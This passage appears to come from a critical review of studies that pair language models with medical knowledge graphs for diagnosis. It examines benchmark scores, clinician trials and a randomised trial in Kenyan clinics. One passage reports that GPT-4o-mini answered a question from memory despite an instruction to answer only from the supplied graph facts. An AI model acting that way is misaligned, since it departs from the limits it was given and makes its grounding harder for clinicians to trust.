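They tested language models only on the intensive care notes. The score in the table compares the medical concepts in the model's answer with those in the reference diagnoses. ChatGPT here is GPT-3.5-turbo, and T5 is a much smaller model that the team trained on the annotated notes.

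| Language model | F-score without graph paths | F-score with graph paths |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no examples in the prompt | 16.04 | 18.21 |
| ChatGPT, three examples | 21.02 | 25.30 |
| ChatGPT, five examples | 20.96 | 26.02 |
| T5, trained on the notes | 26.19 | 27.78 |

With five examples, the paths raised ChatGPT's recall from 22% to 28%. The notes had 3.5 reference concepts on average, so ChatGPT found roughly one per note instead of 0.8. The confidence intervals for the two F-scores don't overlap, so the improvement is probably real, but ChatGPT still missed most of the diagnoses.

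Some of the improvement may come from training data rather than from medical facts in the graph. DR.KNOWS learned from notes with known diagnoses how to rank paths, whereas ChatGPT without the paths had only five examples to learn from. T5 learned from annotated notes with or without the paths. Adding the paths raised the scores of the three T5 versions tested by 1.6 to 3.6 points, compared with 5.1 for ChatGPT. The small T5 model in the table did as well without the graph as ChatGPT did with it.

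### Fifteen omissions against nine

Two medical professionals then reviewed ChatGPT's answers to 92 notes, with and without the graph paths. They judged the reasoning correct in 51 answers with the graph (55%) and 46 without it (50%). Gao and colleagues report P<.001 for the difference. A gap of five answers alone couldn't produce such a small value, so the calculation presumably used the reviewers' full ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

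The reviewers also found omitted diagnoses in 15 answers with the graph (16%) and 9 without it (10%). If the graph had no effect on omissions, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six (P=.16), which is too often to conclude that the graph caused the extra omissions.

The result also does not show that the graph is safe in this respect. If the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples, the true effect could be anywhere from 3 percentage points fewer omissions to 16 points more. An increase of 16 points would mean an extra omission in about one note in six, which no hospital should accept. By the same rough method, the team would have needed about 490 notes for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 10% to 16%.

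The definition of an omission is also unclear. The results describe omissions as omitted diagnoses, but the methods describe them as conclusions the model didn't support with evidence. Leaving out sepsis is a very different mistake from diagnosing it correctly without explaining why, and the count doesn't separate the two or record how serious each mistake was.

The path that suggested an antihistamine allergy, even though the note recorded no known drug allergies, shows how a graph could directly cause harm. Gao and colleagues warn that such a path could lead ChatGPT to make things up. If an invented allergy ended up in a patient's record, a doctor might withhold a drug the patient needed.

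In another case, most of the paths were merely useless, leading from a concept back to itself, such as from a high white cell count to a high white cell count. Two others led to a scrotal hernia and to a chronic excess of one type of white cell, neither of which was relevant to the patient.

### A small gain on Chinese records

In *medIKAL*, Jia, Duan and colleagues (2024) used a much larger set of records and found a much smaller gain. They collected 10,450 Chinese patient records from a medical website, covering 14 hospital departments, and had specialists check the diagnoses in a random sample.

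Their system first prompts the language model for a diagnosis without outside help. A program then looks up the patient's findings in a Chinese medical graph and adds points to every disease linked to them. The points depend on the type of finding, because a current symptom is usually stronger evidence of the disease than other details in the record. The program merges the graph's diseases with the model's own list and moves up those that lie close to most of the findings. Finally, the language model rates how well each disease fits the symptoms, history and other parts of the record, and keeps the diseases with a high enough total.

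| Language model | F1 alone | F1 with medIKAL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 35.48 | 36.93 | 1.45 |
| Qwen 14B | 37.01 | 38.12 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 72B | 39.06 | 40.37 | 1.31 |

A hospital could get the same improvement by replacing the 7B model with the 14B one and leaving out the graph. Jia and colleagues report no confidence intervals. They tried six earlier methods of attaching a graph to the 7B model, and four scored lower than the model alone.

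Their ablations suggest why. The F1 score fell to 34.55 when they left the model's own first diagnosis out of the list of candidates, and to 34.63 when they gave every type of finding the same weight. Both scores are below the 35.48 the model achieved without a graph. MedRAG's vote also counts every finding equally, so it may well have the same weakness.

Jia and colleagues also counted how many of the model's useful first diagnoses were kept, rather than overridden, after the graph was added, which few other teams have done. medIKAL kept most of them, and more than the other graph methods did.

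The team read through the remaining errors and found three main types:

- Diseases with overlapping features were hard to separate. The graph also tended to rank a general disease above its subtypes, such as anaemia above iron-deficiency anaemia.
- The program misread test results. "EF 27%" means that the heart pumps out only 27% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat, which is dangerously low. The program could match it to a raised, reduced or normal value.
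- Some of the recorded diagnoses were poor answer keys. Doctors had listed past diseases as current ones, even when they had nothing to do with the patient's complaint.

The misread test results matter most for patients, because in many diseases a numerical result determines the diagnosis. A graph that stores "reduced ejection fraction" is of little use if the program can't classify 27% as reduced.

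### When always answering "no" does as well

Xie, Cui and colleagues report a far larger gain in *KERAP*, from an average accuracy of 33.7% to 73.4%. GPT-4o-mini had to predict whether a particular diagnosis would appear at the patient's next visit, rather than explain a current illness. The team used 12,353 hospital encounters to predict pneumonia, chronic kidney disease and heart failure, and the records of 7,780 stroke patients to predict later cognitive impairment.

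KERAP finds the disease in a graph with more than 48 million relations and has a language model summarise what the graph contains about it. The model makes a prediction from the patient's record and the facts associated with the disease. It is then given a list of supposedly unrelated factors and told to check its prediction cautiously. The table compares KERAP with a single direct question, a similar multi-stage process without the graph, and a program that answers "no" for every patient. The last column is calculated from the share of patients who had each diagnosis.

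| Diagnosis at the next visit | Direct question | Several stages, no graph | KERAP | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive impairment after stroke | 21.3% | 24.0% | 72.4% | 77.7% |
| Pneumonia | 33.8% | 66.6% | 74.2% | 78.3% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 33.5% | 70.6% | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Heart failure | 46.2% | 58.5% | 70.8% | 60.8% |
| **Average** | **33.7%** | **54.9%** | **73.4%** | **72.8%** |

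KERAP's average accuracy is less than one percentage point higher than that of a program that uses no patient data. Asking GPT-4o-mini directly gave such low accuracy because the model predicted the disease for nearly every patient, so almost any change that made it answer "no" more often would have raised its accuracy.

Accuracy is a poor measure here. KERAP does better on the F1 score that Xie and colleagues also report, which averages over the patients with and without the diagnosis. KERAP's average is 72.2%, whereas always answering "no" would score about 62%. Most of that advantage comes from kidney disease and heart failure, so KERAP was probably using some informative features of those patients' records. Logistic regression and random forests, two standard statistical methods, still did about 2 points better than KERAP after training on 500 to 1,000 labelled patients.

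Errors in the prompts are another reason for caution. One example lists high blood pressure as unrelated to chronic kidney disease, though it is one of the main causes. Another counts the graph's statement that pravastatin doesn't treat cognitive dysfunction as evidence against that diagnosis, though whether a drug treats a disease has no bearing on whether the patient has it. The model's final prediction was right in both examples, so the published result would not have revealed either error.

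### Why rare diseases might be different

Language models learn about a disease largely from what people have written about it, and people write much less about rare diseases. A rare disease affects fewer than one person in 2,000, and the average delay in diagnosis is four to eight years, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*. In *Systematic analysis of ChatGPT, Google search and Llama 2*, Sandmann, Riepenhausen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google search on 110 cases. All three did better on common diseases than on rare ones.

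A knowledge graph needs only one good entry for each disease. If a single article describes the five known patients with a syndrome, a specialist can turn it into a list of findings that a program will retrieve as readily as the symptoms of flu. A language model, by contrast, may have seen that article once among billions of pages. Many genetic diseases also cause unusual combinations of features, so a few findings can greatly narrow the possible diagnoses.

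To make up for the shortage of patients, Alsentzer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Few Shot Learning for Phenotype-Driven Diagnosis of Patients with Rare Genetic Diseases*, trained a neural network on simulated patients and a graph of rare diseases. They used different diseases for training and validation to check how the network would perform on a disease it had not been trained to diagnose.

The same shortage limits the graph, though. An entry based on five published patients will leave out anything those five didn't have. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) describes a language model trained on rare-disease texts and joined to a graph of genes and symptoms. It notes that lists of standard symptom terms leave out tissue samples, past treatments and exposures, which are also useful clues.

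### A graph of facial features

Many genetic disorders affect the shape of the face. In *Graph retrieval augmented large language models*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a graph of 225 diseases, 397 genes and 2,623 facial features from 509 papers on such disorders. They tested eight language models on 100 cases from those papers and 100 from a separate patient database. They asked every question five times and checked the answers by hand.

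The program searched the graph in two ways. In one, the language model wrote a formal database query. In the other, the program looked for the entries most similar to the patient. The table shows the eight models' average accuracy when they had to name the disease without a list of options.

| Cases | No graph | Written query | Similarity search |
|---|---|---|---|
| From papers in the graph | 54.6% | 75.7% | 87.7% |
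| From outside the graph | 41.8% | 48.3% | 63.6% |

When a case came from a paper in the graph, the program could often retrieve facts from the article describing the patient, so the cases from outside the graph are the fairer test. The gain of nearly 22 points on those cases is still large. GPT-4o's accuracy on them rose from 48.0% to 71.6%, so the graph helped the stronger models too.

When the system used written queries, its accuracy depended on how well the model could write them. Gemini-pro could hardly write them, and its accuracy on cases outside the graph fell from 22.4% to 0.8%. This programming failure made the system almost useless, even though the graph held the same medical facts for every model.

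The questions were also easier than they seem, because they included the patient's genetic mutation. One example describes a five-year-old girl with a mutation in the gene CHD7 and asks for her disease. The answer is CHARGE syndrome, which CHD7 mutations cause. A doctor with that test result could look up the gene in a catalogue instead of relying on the girl's face alone. Song and colleagues don't report how well the models did without the gene, so much of the gain may come from looking up genes rather than recognising facial features.

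### Symptom catalogues against language models

Programs that compare a patient's symptoms with a catalogue were helping to diagnose genetic diseases before language models could. In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Reese, Chimirri and colleagues compared one of these programs, Exomiser, with seven language models on 5,213 published patient cases. Exomiser compares the patient's features with those of each disease in the Human Phenotype Ontology. It can also use genetic data, but the team gave it only the features.

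| | Right disease first | Right disease in the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Exomiser | 35.5% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview, the best language model | 23.6% | 36.8% |

This is the largest comparison of its kind, and it supports the idea that curated facts matter more when diseases are rare. In Singh's experiment, by contrast, a scorer based on the same ontology found the right disease in only 5% of unusual cases. Better input probably explains much of the difference. Experts had coded each patient in Reese and colleagues' study by hand, using an average of 16 standard terms, whereas Singh's program extracted the symptoms itself and sometimes turned a denied symptom into its opposite.

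The test suited Exomiser in some ways. Some of the team helped develop Exomiser, and the ontology may contain facts from the same published patients used in the test. The language models received the coded terms in a fixed template instead of a doctor's description. One of the models, o1-preview, dates from September 2024. Reese and colleagues didn't test a language model that could consult the catalogue.

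Two studies published in 2026 did combine them. In *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning*, Weike Zhao, Wu and colleagues describe DeepRare, in which a language model directs more than 40 tools and sources of medical knowledge. Given only standard symptom terms, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first for an average of 57.2% of patients, nearly 24 percentage points more than the next best method. On 168 patients with several kinds of data, it reached 69.1%, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser, a difference of about 22 patients. DeepRare is probably the strongest published system for rare diseases, but it uses so many tools that its lead can't be attributed to a graph.

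Guo, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *KGRD*, made a more direct comparison, on 420 children with rare diseases. KGRD adds a knowledge graph to a language model and imitates parts of how a medical team weighs evidence. AADC News' *AI framework improves rare disease diagnosis support in pediatric cases* reports that the best version suggested a useful diagnosis for 81.9% of the children, compared with 73.6% for the same language model alone, a difference of 35 children. A suggestion counted as useful if it was close enough to the confirmed diagnosis, which is more lenient than requiring an exact match. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, even if the two results are treated as separate samples, which gives a plausible range of about 3 to 14 points. The structured reasoning may also have contributed to the gain, as it did in GraphDx.

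*KGRD* is the best evidence so far that a graph helps with rare diseases, because the language model was already right for nearly three-quarters of the children and still improved with the graph.

The form of the knowledge may matter as much as who wrote it. *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition* describes GEN-KnowRD, which generates a structured profile of each rare disease and matches patients to the profiles with simple programs. On six public test sets and two groups of hospital patients, GEN-KnowRD did better than a language model reasoning from start to finish, a method based on the Human Phenotype Ontology, and a method based on expert reports.

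All the patients in the tests by Song, Reese and Guo and their colleagues had a rare disease, so the results can't show how often a system would suggest one for a child with an ordinary illness, who might then go through months of genetic tests. Most studies also evaluate only the system's answer. One exception is *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for clinical decision support*, in which clinicians used a graph for pseudohypoparathyroidism, a rare hormone disorder.

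### DXplain against GPT-4 and Gemini

DXplain, the expert system from the 1980s, stores the same kind of knowledge as a diagnostic graph. It covers more than 2,680 diseases and 6,100 findings, with hundreds of thousands of entries on how they relate. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases.

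The cases avoid some of the usual problems with old records. They came from real patients at three academic medical centres. Definitive tests, later follow-up or an autopsy had established each diagnosis, and the case writers had removed any information that made the answer obvious. As far as Feldman and colleagues could tell, nobody had published the cases, so the language models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

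Each system listed 25 possible diseases per case. The table shows how often the right one was on the list.

| | DXplain | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With laboratory results | 26 of 36 (72%) | 23 of 36 (64%) | 21 of 36 (58%) |
| Without laboratory results | 20 of 36 (56%) | 15 of 36 (42%) | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| In the top five, with laboratory results | 14 of 36 (39%) | 13 of 36 (36%) | 8 of 36 (22%) |

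None of the differences was statistically significant. A list of 25 diagnoses is also much longer than most doctors would work through, and DXplain placed the correct diagnosis in its top five in only one more case than GPT-4 did.

DXplain also had more human help than the language models. Three physicians read each case and marked the findings, and two members of the research team translated them into the program's vocabulary. The language models received the original text. Feldman and colleagues work in the laboratory that makes DXplain, but the two who entered the findings didn't know the diagnoses.

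The systems often missed different diseases. In nine of the 36 cases, DXplain did not list the right disease in any version of the test, but at least one language model found it in six of those nine. DXplain found more than half of the diseases that each language model missed. Together, the three systems listed the right disease in 33 cases, although a doctor would have had to read up to 75 suggestions per case to benefit.

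Feldman and colleagues traced several of DXplain's failures to particular entries. The profile of cryoglobulinaemia, a disorder of abnormal blood proteins, lacked one of the patient's laboratory findings. In a patient with a tear in the aorta, the program counted three weeks of chest pain too heavily against the diagnosis. An editor can correct both entries, just as a specialist can correct a fact in a knowledge graph.

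Because the systems missed different cases, Feldman and colleagues propose combining them. A language model could read the doctor's note and enter the findings into DXplain, which would remove the slowest step, and their preliminary work suggests this is reliable. Each system could also review diseases that only the other had listed. Mass General Brigham's *Traditional diagnostic decision support systems outperform generative AI* describes this combination as the best approach, but nobody seems to have published a test of a DXplain hybrid since.

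The closest later example is a system for diagnosing appendicitis in children. According to PulseAugur's *Hybrid LLM-ML system improves pediatric appendicitis diagnosis*, a language model extracts the findings from a doctor's text and a separate statistical program estimates the risk. On German hospital data, the system missed fewer cases of appendicitis than language models working alone. The statistical program learned from patient data instead of a curated table, so the result supports dividing the work this way but isn't evidence for using a graph.

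GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 are now old, and newer models might well beat DXplain on the same 36 cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports a 2026 study of 21 language models on 29 standard cases. Every model failed more than 80% of the questions about differential diagnosis, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*. But an answer failed unless it was completely correct, so a list that included the right disease but left out one alternative could count as a failure, although Feldman and colleagues would have counted it as a success.

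## Studies with clinicians and in working clinics

A correct answer helps a patient only if a clinician reads it, believes it and acts on it. Few researchers have watched clinicians use a language model with a diagnostic graph, and those who did worked with simulated patients. The larger trials, including one with 9,691 real patients, tested language models without a graph.

### Ten doctors and a graph of two diseases

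For *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for clinical decision support*, Saidu and Wall of the University of West London asked ten doctors, nine of whom had no more than three years' experience, to diagnose three simulated patients. Two of the patients had forms of pseudohypoparathyroidism, in which the body resists the hormone that controls calcium. Doctors sometimes mistake the disease for epilepsy because low calcium can cause spasms that look like seizures. The first of these patients was a 34-year-old woman with abnormal blood tests, and the second was a nine-year-old girl with normal blood tests who was short for her age and had a round face and short fingers. The third patient, a 55-year-old woman just back from Ghana, had severe malaria.

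Saidu and Wall built their graph by hand from textbooks, guidelines and research papers. It has 160 nodes and 252 links, and covers pseudohypoparathyroidism and epilepsy but not malaria. GPT-4o-mini received each doctor's question with up to 1,000 facts from the graph and an instruction to answer only from those facts.

Each doctor first worked through the cases unaided, with the interviewer playing the patient, and then repeated them with the tool. No comparison group repeated the cases without the tool, or with GPT-4o-mini but no graph.

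The paper gives two versions of the diagnostic results. The table counts any form of pseudohypoparathyroidism as correct.

| Patient | Without the tool | With the tool, from the doctor-by-doctor results | With the tool, from the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 34 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Girl of nine | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The rise is large in both versions, but the graph contained only two diseases, so a doctor who asked about low calcium or short fingers could hardly be led to any other diagnosis. A tool for an ordinary clinic would have to pick this disease out of thousands. Nine of the doctors also saw the woman before the girl, and by the second round all of them had already spent several minutes thinking about both patients.

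In the malaria case, only four of the ten doctors diagnosed malaria, yet seven were highly confident in their assessment, and most chose not to consult the tool. The three who tried it got a message that the information was not in its knowledge base, which is the right response for a disease outside the graph. But a tool that responds only when asked can't help doctors who don't consult it because they are confident in a wrong diagnosis.

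Saidu and Wall recorded satisfaction separately. Eight doctors felt that the tool improved the diagnostic process, and six trusted it mostly or completely. Saidu and Wall report in their summary that seven found it easy to use, but only four gave it that rating individually. The doctors were also an average of 135 seconds faster per case in the second round. Saidu and Wall credit the tool for this in the abstract, but they rightly warn in the methods section that the doctors already knew the cases.

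In a separate test of ten factual questions, GPT-4o-mini correctly named the gene behind the disease, although none of the facts it had received supported the answer. It had presumably answered from memory, despite the instruction.

### One graph behind two screens

The DiagLink study had a proper comparison, but the comparison was between screens. Zhou and colleagues recruited 12 practising physicians and 12 people to play patients, using sample cases from a British medical exam. Each physician saw three patients, one with each of three systems:

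- DiagLink collects the patient's history through a guided conversation, then shows the physician three suggested diagnoses next to the evidence from the graph.
- A delayed version is identical, except that the suggestions stay hidden until the physician gives explicit confirmation.
- The baseline has the same language model (GPT-4.1) and the same graph (PrimeKG), but the physician has to chat with the patient, query the model and search the graph separately.

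| | DiagLink | Delayed version | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis first | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Right diagnosis in the first three | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Average time | 7.8 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 18.6 minutes |

Two experts judged the diagnoses, accepting closely related diseases as well as exact matches. DiagLink's two-case lead over the baseline could easily be chance. Even if its physicians solved every case the baseline's physicians solved, plus two more, chance would produce a gap that lopsided half the time.

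The time saving is much clearer. The physicians had 20 minutes per case, and with the baseline they used nearly all of it on average, so some may have run out of time before reaching a diagnosis.

Satisfaction was also higher with DiagLink than with the baseline. The physicians' average workload rating fell from 12.5 to 6.8 on a 20-point scale, and the people playing patients rated how relaxed they felt at 4.6 out of 5, compared with 2.3. These results are evidence that DiagLink's screen is well designed, but they don't show that a graph helps physicians, because the baseline had the same graph.

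### The hospital test that MedRAG's team planned

In their follow-up paper, Zhao and colleagues added speech input to MedRAG and had four experienced doctors compare its responses with GPT-4o's on three test cases. The doctors preferred MedRAG on all five criteria, which included clinical relevance and trust, and by the widest margin on whether they would adopt it. They also rated the interface, so they could presumably tell which system was which. The paper doesn't report the hospital test the team had planned, or compare the doctors' diagnoses with and without MedRAG.

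None of these three teams measured misdiagnosis in real patients, and the published evaluations of MedRAG, DR.KNOWS, medIKAL and DiagLink don't include a trial that measured it. A hospital may still have run such a trial of a graph-grounded language model, and China, where several of the systems come from, would be a good place to look.

The closest results come from software without a language model. Zhou and colleagues cite an evaluation of Ada, a symptom checker for the public that combines a medical knowledge graph with a program for updating disease probabilities. On data from American emergency patients, Ada's top three diagnoses included the right one about 63% of the time, and its advice on how urgently to seek care was unsafe for 14% of patients. They also cite a multi-hospital study of TREWS, a machine-learning program that monitors hospital records for early signs of sepsis. Its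 use was associated with an 18.7% relative fall in deaths among patients with sepsis. An effect on deaths is far easier to detect for TREWS than for a general diagnostic system, because TREWS looks for a single dangerous disease in which a delay of hours matters.

### Physicians with GPT-4

The best trials tested language models without a diagnostic graph, so their results can't be attributed to one. But they show what tends to happen after a model produces a good answer, and the same difficulties would arise for a model with a graph.

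*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 American physicians, who had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned them in training. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references.

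For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and the next steps. Two graders who didn't know which group had written an answer scored every part of it on a points scheme. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better with GPT-4.

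The research team also gave the cases to GPT-4 directly, and its median score was 92%. Most of the points were for the reasoning and the next steps, so this isn't the percentage of patients it diagnosed correctly. GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it, but the physicians who used it scored only slightly higher than those who didn't.

The results look a little better for GPT-4 when only the final diagnosis is counted. The odds that this diagnosis was at least partly right were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.0. A useful gain in accuracy remains possible, but the trial was too small to confirm it or rule it out.

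Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may not have known how to prompt the model well. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds, but the physicians got no training. The physicians may also have stuck to their first impression or dismissed suggestions that contradicted it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

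Later trials found larger effects on other tasks. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to manage five patients, again with or without GPT-4. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case. This result provides little evidence about misdiagnosis, because the physicians were choosing treatments or tests rather than naming the disease.

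*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports a trial of diagnosis with 68 medical students. Students with a language model put the right disease first in 77.5% of their answers, compared with 32.4% for students without one. For granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%.

The students probably gained more than the physicians because they knew less. A student who has barely heard of a disease can't diagnose it, but the model can name it for them. A physician with several years of practice has more often thought of the right disease already and has to distinguish it from similar ones. If so, a diagnostic graph would help experienced doctors only by improving that choice, and in MedRAG's own results the graph made little difference to such mistakes.

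### Orthopaedic doctors take a second look

Experienced doctors are in the same position as the students when they face rare diseases. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 42 Chinese orthopaedic physicians to diagnose 40 written cases, each with a different rare disease. Later the same day, the physicians diagnosed the same cases again after seeing Claude Sonnet 4.5's main diagnosis and five alternatives for each, with brief reasons. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the suggestions could be wrong.

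| | First round | After seeing the suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 27 mid-level physicians | 42.2% | 68.8% |
| 15 senior physicians | 58.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 90.0% | |

Every physician improved, by 17.5 to 35 percentage points. Of the 1,680 pairs of answers, 435 changed from wrong to right and none changed from right to wrong. Reviewers checked each answer against the reference diagnosis without knowing which physician had written it, and they usually counted a broader or narrower name as wrong.

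The study design can't separate the effect of the suggestions from the effect of a second attempt. The physicians had already read each case and perhaps noticed which ones troubled them, and some would have changed their minds on a second reading anyway. A control group that repeated the cases without suggestions would have measured this. I suspect the second attempt explains only a small part of the gain, since rereading a case doesn't teach anyone the name of a disease they don't know, but there is no way to check this from the study.

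The study also leaves open how much Claude's suggestions would help physicians who could look things up. The physicians could not consult a book or a website in either round, so the study compares Claude with memory alone. A doctor who suspects a rare disease would normally look it up. Goh and colleagues allowed their control group the usual references, which made the comparison more realistic and made it harder for GPT-4 to improve on the control group.

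The cases also favoured the model. They were short texts without the X-rays or scans that orthopaedic doctors rely on heavily. Li and colleagues wrote them from symptom descriptions in a national registry of rare diseases, and Claude may have learned similar descriptions in training. Like the rare-disease tests of graphs, the study included no patients with ordinary illnesses, so it can't measure false alarms. Both rounds took place on one day, so nobody knows whether the physicians would recognise the same diseases without help a month later.

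### Fourteen days after a clinic visit in Kenya

The strongest evidence on patients comes from Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda's software sends what the officer types to a language model, which returns a green, yellow or red signal with comments on the diagnosis and treatment.

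An earlier study of the system, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covered about 40,000 visits and found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors with the model, according to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at 16 of the clinics to find out whether patients did better.

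Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without GPT-4o and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients after three days and again after 14. The main outcome was treatment failure, defined as coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two family physicians judged each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used the model.

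| | With GPT-4o | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the model, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so chance could explain the result.

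The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the effect because the split between the two groups varied widely by clinic. One clinic had 1,088 patients seen with the model and 401 seen without it, while another had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics that supplied most of the model's patients, the raw rates would hide a benefit. In 14 of the 16 clinics, the estimate favoured the model.

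Agweyu and colleagues estimate from the adjusted result that there would be five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was optimistic for a tool that only comments on a consultation. The results make such a large effect unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. The trial is also too small to establish safety. Reviewers attributed none of the deaths or admissions to the model, but a harm affecting one patient in several thousand could easily go unnoticed.

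Treatment failure is only loosely related to misdiagnosis. At least one diagnosis was a febrile or infectious illness in 60% of patients, and many such illnesses clear up even if the officer misdiagnoses them. Someone with an early cancer could feel no worse after 14 days and be counted as a success. A correctly diagnosed patient may also fail to recover because the medicine doesn't work.

A separate review of 2,000 visits looked at diagnosis more directly. Physicians rated the officers' notes, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the model (interval 1.28 to 2.36). The result is promising, but the officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in their notes rather than in their understanding of the patient.

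### Chatbots in the hands of the public

Patients who consult a chatbot at home have no clinician to catch its mistakes. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual method, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten written scenarios. They then listed the conditions they suspected and chose how urgently to seek care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

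Three doctors had agreed on the right level of urgency for each scenario, and four others had drawn up the list of relevant conditions. When the models received the whole scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Chatbot users chose the right level of urgency about as often as the control group, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

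The transcripts show that accuracy was lost at two stages. In conversation with real people, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added the rest. The remaining loss occurred when users left a correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were barely better than chance at identifying the correct ones.

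Small differences in wording could greatly change the advice. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. The simulated users got better results than the real people, and their scores only weakly predicted the real ones. This is reason to doubt the simulated consultations that researchers have used to test MedKGI and other graph-based questioners, although those systems play the doctor and ask most of the questions themselves. The human participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse than someone reading from a page. All three chatbots are now old, and newer ones may be better at drawing out the missing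 information.

### Ignored advice, over-reliance and workflow

The link between a model's accuracy and its users' accuracy can be written as a short formula:

*A* = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *w*

Here *p* is the share of cases the model gets right, *r* is how often the user is right when the model is right, and *w* is how often the user is right when the model is wrong. Ignoring the model's advice lowers *r*, and over-relying on it lowers *w*.

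Suppose a graph raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 75%. The table shows the accuracy of two invented groups of users, one that is cautious about the model's suggestions and one that mostly follows them.

| | Model right in 60% of cases | Model right in 75% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious users (*r* = 80%, *w* = 40%) | 64% | 70% |
| Trusting users (*r* = 90%, *w* = 20%) | 62% | 72.5% |

The model gains 15 points and the cautious users gain six. The graph may also increase people's trust in the model, because an answer shown with a stored fact looks better supported. With these numbers, extra trust helps only if the model is right in more than two-thirds of cases. Feto and colleagues found no sign that well-cited answers were more often correct, so a graph could plausibly increase trust more than accuracy.

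Clinicians often ignored advice in the studies that allow an estimate. Claude's main diagnosis was right for 36 of the 40 orthopaedic cases, so the 42 physicians saw a correct suggestion 1,512 times. They gave only 1,243 correct answers in the second round, which means they must have ignored a correct suggestion at least 269 times, or 18% of the time. Li and colleagues didn't record the physicians' reasons.

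In Kenya, a panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts, the most serious kind. It judged the model's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' decisions about the advice justified in only 284 cases. If that judgement is fair, following the advice more fully could bring a larger benefit than the trial found.

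Over-reliance is harder to find in these studies, partly because the models were seldom wrong when the user was right. No orthopaedic physician abandoned a correct diagnosis, but Claude's main diagnosis was wrong in only four cases. In each of those, at least half of the mid-level physicians and at least half of the senior physicians had been wrong from the start, so at most 80 of the 808 correct first answers were exposed to a wrong main suggestion. A better test would include many more cases in which the model is confidently wrong about a disease that most doctors recognise.

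Zhou and colleagues looked for over-reliance by comparing DiagLink with the version that delayed its suggestions. Physicians using the delayed version got one more case right, and the team concluded that DiagLink has no noticeable anchoring effect (a pull towards the first diagnosis a doctor sees). Twelve cases are far too few to support that conclusion. More encouragingly, the physicians' average trust rating was 81 out of 100 for correct suggestions and 30 for incorrect ones, so they could usually tell them apart.

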